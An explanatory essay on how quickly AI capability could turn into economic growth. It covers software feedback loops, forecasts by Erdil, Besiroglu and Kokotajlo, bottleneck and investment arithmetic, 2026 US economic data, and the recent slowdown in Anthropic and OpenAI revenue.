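Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI progress depends on the wider world, through broad automation, physical investment and data from use. They therefore expect large economic effects before AI surpasses people at everything. Both worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, they called an intelligence explosion implausible and predicted full automation in 2045 or later. They still expected the economy to end up doubling every year or two.

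Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible loop in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips and data, and those make AI better. If algorithms didn't improve, the loop through chips alone would sustain an acceleration once each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised income by about 15%. In the AI Futures Project's data, the leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, which is almost exactly that rate. A single company may therefore already be near the threshold.

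The world economy is nowhere near a feedback loop in which AI drives its own growth, because AI has added little to total output so far. A company can also grow by taking chips and customers from others, but the world as a whole can't. At world scale, the speed of the loop depends on how quickly chip factories and power stations can be built and permission to build obtained. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

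The order of events so far only partly fits Erdil and Besiroglu's view. METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up came while economic growth was still normal, which looks more like research accelerating before the economy does. But AI companies have also been spending enormous sums on computing power, which they need customers or investors to pay for, so the speed-up doesn't show what research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

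Timing also depends on how strong the software loop is. Global AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. In the example with *r* = 1.2, ten doublings of software efficiency take 38 months, during which computing capacity would grow about 40-fold at that pace. Investment would drive much of the progress, and the economy would have some time to react. At *r* = 2, the same software gain takes 20 months, and capacity grows only about sevenfold. Either way, the gain would arrive before world output could complete a four-year doubling, unless that doubling had already begun.

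### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has become less dismissive of a software explosion. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of one within about three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil described it as a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to justify a higher probability.

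Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects a large acceleration to follow, though he isn't certain, and thinks current weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly. Lifland and colleagues report a similar timescale from Davidson's simple model, which gives superintelligence in around a year if the software loop can sustain itself.

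The two men agreed that their probabilities weren't enormously far apart, and modest differences on the separate premises could produce the gap. A 50% chance that AI research is fully automated in time, and a 30% chance that the loop then runs that far, give a combined probability of 15%. Raising both chances to about 70% gives about 50%. Given how uncertain *r* and the role of experiments are, 70% seems high for the loop, but the published estimates don't rule it out.

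Their predictions for 2027 differ more sharply. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on the video-game store Steam.

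## How quickly capability turns into economic growth

Even if Kokotajlo is right and superintelligence arrives in 2027, economic growth might not follow quickly. AI would still need people for whatever it couldn't or wasn't allowed to do, as well as buildings, machines, and firms willing to change how they work. Some economists think these limits will keep growth modest for years, while several people at AI companies expect growth of 10% a year or far more.

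### When the remaining tasks become the limit

Suppose AI makes some of the economy's tasks free and leaves the others as expensive as before. The gain depends on the share of costs those tasks made up and on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *σ* is 0, people need all tasks in fixed proportions. If *σ* is 0.5, a 1% fall in a task's relative price leads people to use about 0.5% more of it relative to other tasks. When the free tasks made up a share *a* of all costs and *σ* is below 1, output rises by a factor of

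1 / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Tadepalli's limit on automated research has the same form. If the tasks that make up half of all costs become free and tasks can't substitute for one another, output doubles, because the workers and machines that did those tasks can do the others instead. If *σ* is 0.5, output quadruples, because people also use the free tasks in place of some that still cost money. The table gives the extra yearly growth if these gains arrive evenly over ten years.

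| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if half of costs disappear | Extra growth a year | Gain if a fifth of costs disappear | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold | 7% | 1.25-fold | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 15% | 1.56-fold | 5% |
| 0.8 | 32-fold | 41% | 3.05-fold | 12% |

The calculation exaggerates the gain by assuming that AI costs nothing to run, and that displaced workers and machines move to the remaining tasks at once and do them equally well. It also assumes that nobody invents new goods or better ways to do the remaining tasks, which understates the gain. If the automated half became ten times cheaper rather than free, output would rise only 2.3-fold with *σ* at 0.5, adding about 9% a year instead of 15%.

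Half of all costs is also a large share to eliminate. Only about half of world output pays for human labour, so if AI did half of that labour and nothing else got cheaper, costs would fall by a quarter. That would add about 3% or 6% a year to output over ten years.

Nobody knows the right value of *σ* for AI, and the results are very sensitive to it. It is probably higher over longer periods, because people can redesign what they produce. A bank can't run a branch without staff, for example, but over several years it can close the branch and serve its customers through an app.

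The limit also rises steeply as AI gets closer to doing everything. If 90% of costs disappear, output rises tenfold with *σ* at 0 and a hundredfold with *σ* at 0.5. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong when AI can do half the economy's work and much weaker when it can do nearly all of it, including physical work.

### Spending moves to what stays scarce

Spending shifts away from tasks that AI makes cheaper, as it shifted from software to nursing care in the earlier example. When *σ* is 0.5, tasks that start as half of all spending fall to 24% if their price drops tenfold, and to 9% if their price drops a hundredfold.

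In their September 2026 essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas list several places the money could go, including messy jobs that resist automation, scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. Land will probably stay scarce whatever AI can do. It is less certain that people will keep paying for human teachers or carers once AI and robots are much better and cheaper.

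### Buildings and machines

Suppose a country's buildings and machines are worth three years of its output, and 5% of them wear out each year. To grow by *g* a year without changing that ratio, it has to invest 3 × (*g* + 5%) of its output. Growth of 3% takes 24% of output, growth of 10% takes 45%, and growth of 20% takes 75%, which leaves only a quarter for everything else.

AI could reduce the need for new capital. A factory can produce more without a new building by running three shifts instead of one, and better designs could make machines cheaper. But someone still has to build the extra power stations and robots, and the existing economy will have to produce the first generation of robot factories.

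### Firms and laws

Firms that adopt AI also have to integrate it with their systems, which is often expensive. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, distinguishes this one-off cost from the cost of running the AI. It also explains why large gains on single tasks may add little to a firm's output. Making one task 10% faster doesn't help much if the delay is somewhere else.

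Electrification is the usual precedent. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that American factories began to switch to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920 and the change was not complete until the 1940s. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The larger gains came after firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

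AI might spread faster because it can help with the reorganisation, and because new firms can build themselves around it from the start. How much faster depends partly on where AI learns to do each job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by working on real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits its speed. Cotra asks whether more capable AI could instead transfer skills from areas where data is easy to collect. If it could, one new model might be ready for thousands of firms the day it is released.

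So far, the evidence seems to favour Narayanan. Naam reports that the length of the tasks AI could do in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict. OpenAI has more expertise and more reason to adopt AI than almost any other firm.

Laws can limit how much AI increases output, however good the AI becomes. If the law requires a doctor to spend six minutes approving a decision that used to take 30, each doctor can make at most five times as many decisions. Governments could relax such rules, especially if they saw other countries gaining from doing so, but they might tighten them after an accident or widespread job losses.

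### The case for explosive growth

In their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI could make economic growth about ten times faster. In today's economy, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to use them. If AI can do people's work, firms can add AI workers along with machines, and output can keep rising in proportion. They also consider how quickly this AI workforce might expand, and the jump in output from automating many tasks quickly. They examine objections such as regulation and production bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unjustified.

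The pace of growth depends heavily on what an AI worker costs to build. Suppose each one produces $60,000 a year after running costs, and the economy reinvests a quarter of that. If the chips, power supply and robot body cost $20,000, the reinvested $15,000 builds three-quarters of another worker, so the workforce grows 75% a year. If they cost $300,000, it grows 5% a year, even though the AI is equally capable. The higher growth rate would also fall if the workers competed for scarce land or minerals, or if each extra one produced less.

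Moll and Imas accept the theory. They say an ordinary textbook model can produce a growth explosion from harmless-looking numbers, and they think the explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. In their view, double-digit growth requires five things:

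- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy a lot of economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. The chance is probably higher than that, because AI good enough to automate research would probably automate other work faster too. The conditions may also not all be necessary. In the example above, the $20,000 worker gives 75% growth without any improvement in technology.

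Moll and Imas also suggest considering how rich people would become before considering growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% makes people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by the fifteenth requires about 6% a year after that. This is a useful check on forecasts of 10% growth made without working out what that rate implies. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, since most people judge what level is plausible from their experience of ordinary growth.

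### Who expects what

Amodei's suggestion of 10–15% a year, Aschenbrenner's 30% and Douglas's annual doublings all exceed Moll and Imas's baseline. Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's prediction. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, but the company's own economic model mostly shows slower growth than he suggests. According to Moll and Imas, growth stays well within single digits in the model's "modest" and "substantial" scenarios and reaches double digits only in the "extreme" one.

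Moll and Imas think AI insiders may be extrapolating from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models. Insiders could reply that economists extrapolate too, from two centuries in which no machine could do most of what people do.

The two economists have bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a safer claim than the one in their essay, because a year of 12% growth would contradict the essay without losing them the bet.

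Part of the disagreement is about dates. Moll and Imas's period ends between 2036 and 2041, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil could therefore be right about how full automation affects growth even if there is no explosion during most of that period. Kokotajlo's view conflicts with Moll and Imas's much more directly, unless superintelligence takes a decade to affect output.

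The 4–5% baseline seems reasonable if AI leaves a large share of work to people. If AI and robots can do nearly all work by the early 2030s, "extremely unlikely" is too strong, because the remaining bottlenecks would come mainly from land, machines and law. At 4–5% a year, output takes 14 to 18 years to double, so a transformation that Moll and Imas would call massive is still much slower than Christiano's four-year doubling.

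### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI can raise output before anyone does useful work with it, because companies pay people to build data centres. This growth lasts only while investment keeps rising. If AI investment goes from 1% of output to 2%, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth, but if it then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing to the next year's growth.

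Imports reduce the effect further. A $10 billion data centre containing $6 billion of foreign chips adds only $4 billion to domestic output. Soto and colleagues add up American spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. They find that this spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

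The pattern was similar in the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. But chip imports surged, and home building shrank at a 3.3% rate as data centres crowded it out. Consumer spending grew at 3.8%, so AI investment was not the only source of growth.

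Growth from using AI should appear as higher productivity, probably first in industries where AI can do more of the work. Soto and colleagues find that labour productivity has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. But the gap has been fairly steady, so it doesn't show much effect from AI. They would treat a widening gap as possible early evidence of an effect, but caution that these industries may differ for other reasons.

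### The American economy in late 2026

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the latest official estimate, puts US growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. That increase could easily look like the start of a boom. The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter, published a month earlier, was 3.4%.

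An annual rate is how much output would grow in a year if every quarter grew at the same pace, so output actually rose about 1.1% in those three months. Quarterly rates also vary a lot. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The last two quarters average about 3.2% a year, which is healthy but not unusual.

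Productivity has also risen. *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco report that output grew about 2.5% a year over three years, while job growth slowed to almost zero. By the end of that period, output per worker was therefore growing nearly as fast as output.

AI is probably not the main reason for the improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that it mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that AI has so far had small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. AI's effect on prices is clearer. Demand from data centres has raised the prices of components such as memory chips enough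 to increase headline inflation.

Adoption figures depend on who answers and what counts as use.

| Survey | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, Census Bureau, end of 2025 | About 18% |
| US individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | About 41% |
| Businesses in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |

The first two figures come from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the third from American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Census Bureau asks firms about the previous two weeks. Most firms are small, and larger firms adopt AI more often. None of these percentages measures how much work AI does. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

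American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported positive effects from AI and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. If that continues, the number of layoffs will be a poor guide to how much AI is adding to output.

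Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a period of building rather than broad displacement of workers. Large effects could still come later. Carollo and colleagues think large and persistent productivity gains are likely, and the gains from earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, arrived years after the investment. But an economist who expected little from AI would also have predicted most of the 2026 figures, so we can't yet tell from them whether AI's effect is starting slowly or will stay small.

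### AI revenue as an earlier signal

AI companies' revenue should rise before productivity does, because customers start paying before their own output rises. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He argues that companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more from it, and that competition from free models usually keeps prices below the value customers receive.

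Todd calculated that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. He wrote in the spring that the main uncertainty was whether Anthropic, which was growing much faster than OpenAI, could keep up its pace once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

Anthropic's growth has since slowed a great deal, according to the revenue figures in Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*.

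| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth since previous quarter | Growth over a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | – | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 141% | 34-fold |
| Third | $16.8 billion | 45% | 4.4-fold |

Blodget estimates that revenue barely grew between July and September. Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026) reports that an outside estimate in mid-October put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $74 billion, and that the company still expected to reach $110 billion by the end of December. That would take 49% growth in about two and a half months, more than in the whole third quarter.

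Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, the latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was $50 billion at the end of November. It had not risen since September and was almost a fifth below the company's own forecast. According to Huxiu, the widely repeated earlier figure of $70 billion was too high mainly because of a different way of counting revenue, so the gap doesn't mean that sales fell by $20 billion.

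Together the two companies have revenue of about $124 billion a year, roughly 0.12% of world output. Combined annual revenue of $1 trillion would be a useful milestone, because it is about 1% of world output and large enough to matter in national accounts. The companies would reach it in about 17 months if their revenue grew 4.4-fold a year, and in three years if it doubled each year.

Revenue is an imperfect sign of takeoff. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that narrow AI can also earn a lot of money, and that nobody should extrapolate a trend without knowing what causes it.

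### Why revenue slowed while AI sped up

In November, Dwarkesh Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR found, the pace of AI progress had doubled. Until then, the leading company's revenue had grown by roughly the same factor for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that relationship had held, doubling the pace of progress would have squared the yearly growth factor, turning threefold growth into ninefold growth, for example. Growth slowed instead, which weakens the basis for forecasts that use revenue to predict Automated Coder.

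Part of the answer may be that the earlier pace couldn't last. Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first three months of the year, and he doubted there was enough computing power to sustain that. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei had also expected the company's tenfold yearly growth to start levelling off in 2026, because adoption is fast "but not infinitely fast".

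Competition probably explains some of the slowdown too. Huxiu notes that OpenAI released a stronger model in July, Meta and Microsoft began using more of their own AI tools, and Chinese companies offered cheap open models. Anthropic also chose to limit sales connected with distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. Competition can hold down what AI companies earn even as customers get more from AI. But if customers had only moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI's revenue would have risen.

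Another possibility is that AI companies are keeping more of their computing power for themselves. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an August interview with the founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses a shift from serving customers to training as self-improving AI gets closer. According to 许 (Xu) in *SemiAnalysis创始人*, the founder's explanation is that companies expect a much higher return from using chips for their own research than from selling AI to outsiders.

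Suppose a company's computing power grows by 50% while the share that serves customers falls from 60% to 45%. Computing power for customers rises by only 12.5%, while computing power for research more than doubles. Revenue growth could then slow because research was speeding up. METR found that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster, which is evidence against a large shift of this kind at Anthropic, although the company could have used the extra chips for experiments.

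The speed-up METR measured was also for well-specified tasks. Customers may have little use for an AI that has become much better at gradable problems if it still can't learn how their business works. If this is the main reason revenue is weak, revenue should recover when AI gets better at learning on the job. If the main reason is that companies are diverting chips to research, revenue could stay weak until research is no longer more profitable than serving customers. Companies could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by publishing how much of their computing power serves customers each quarter.
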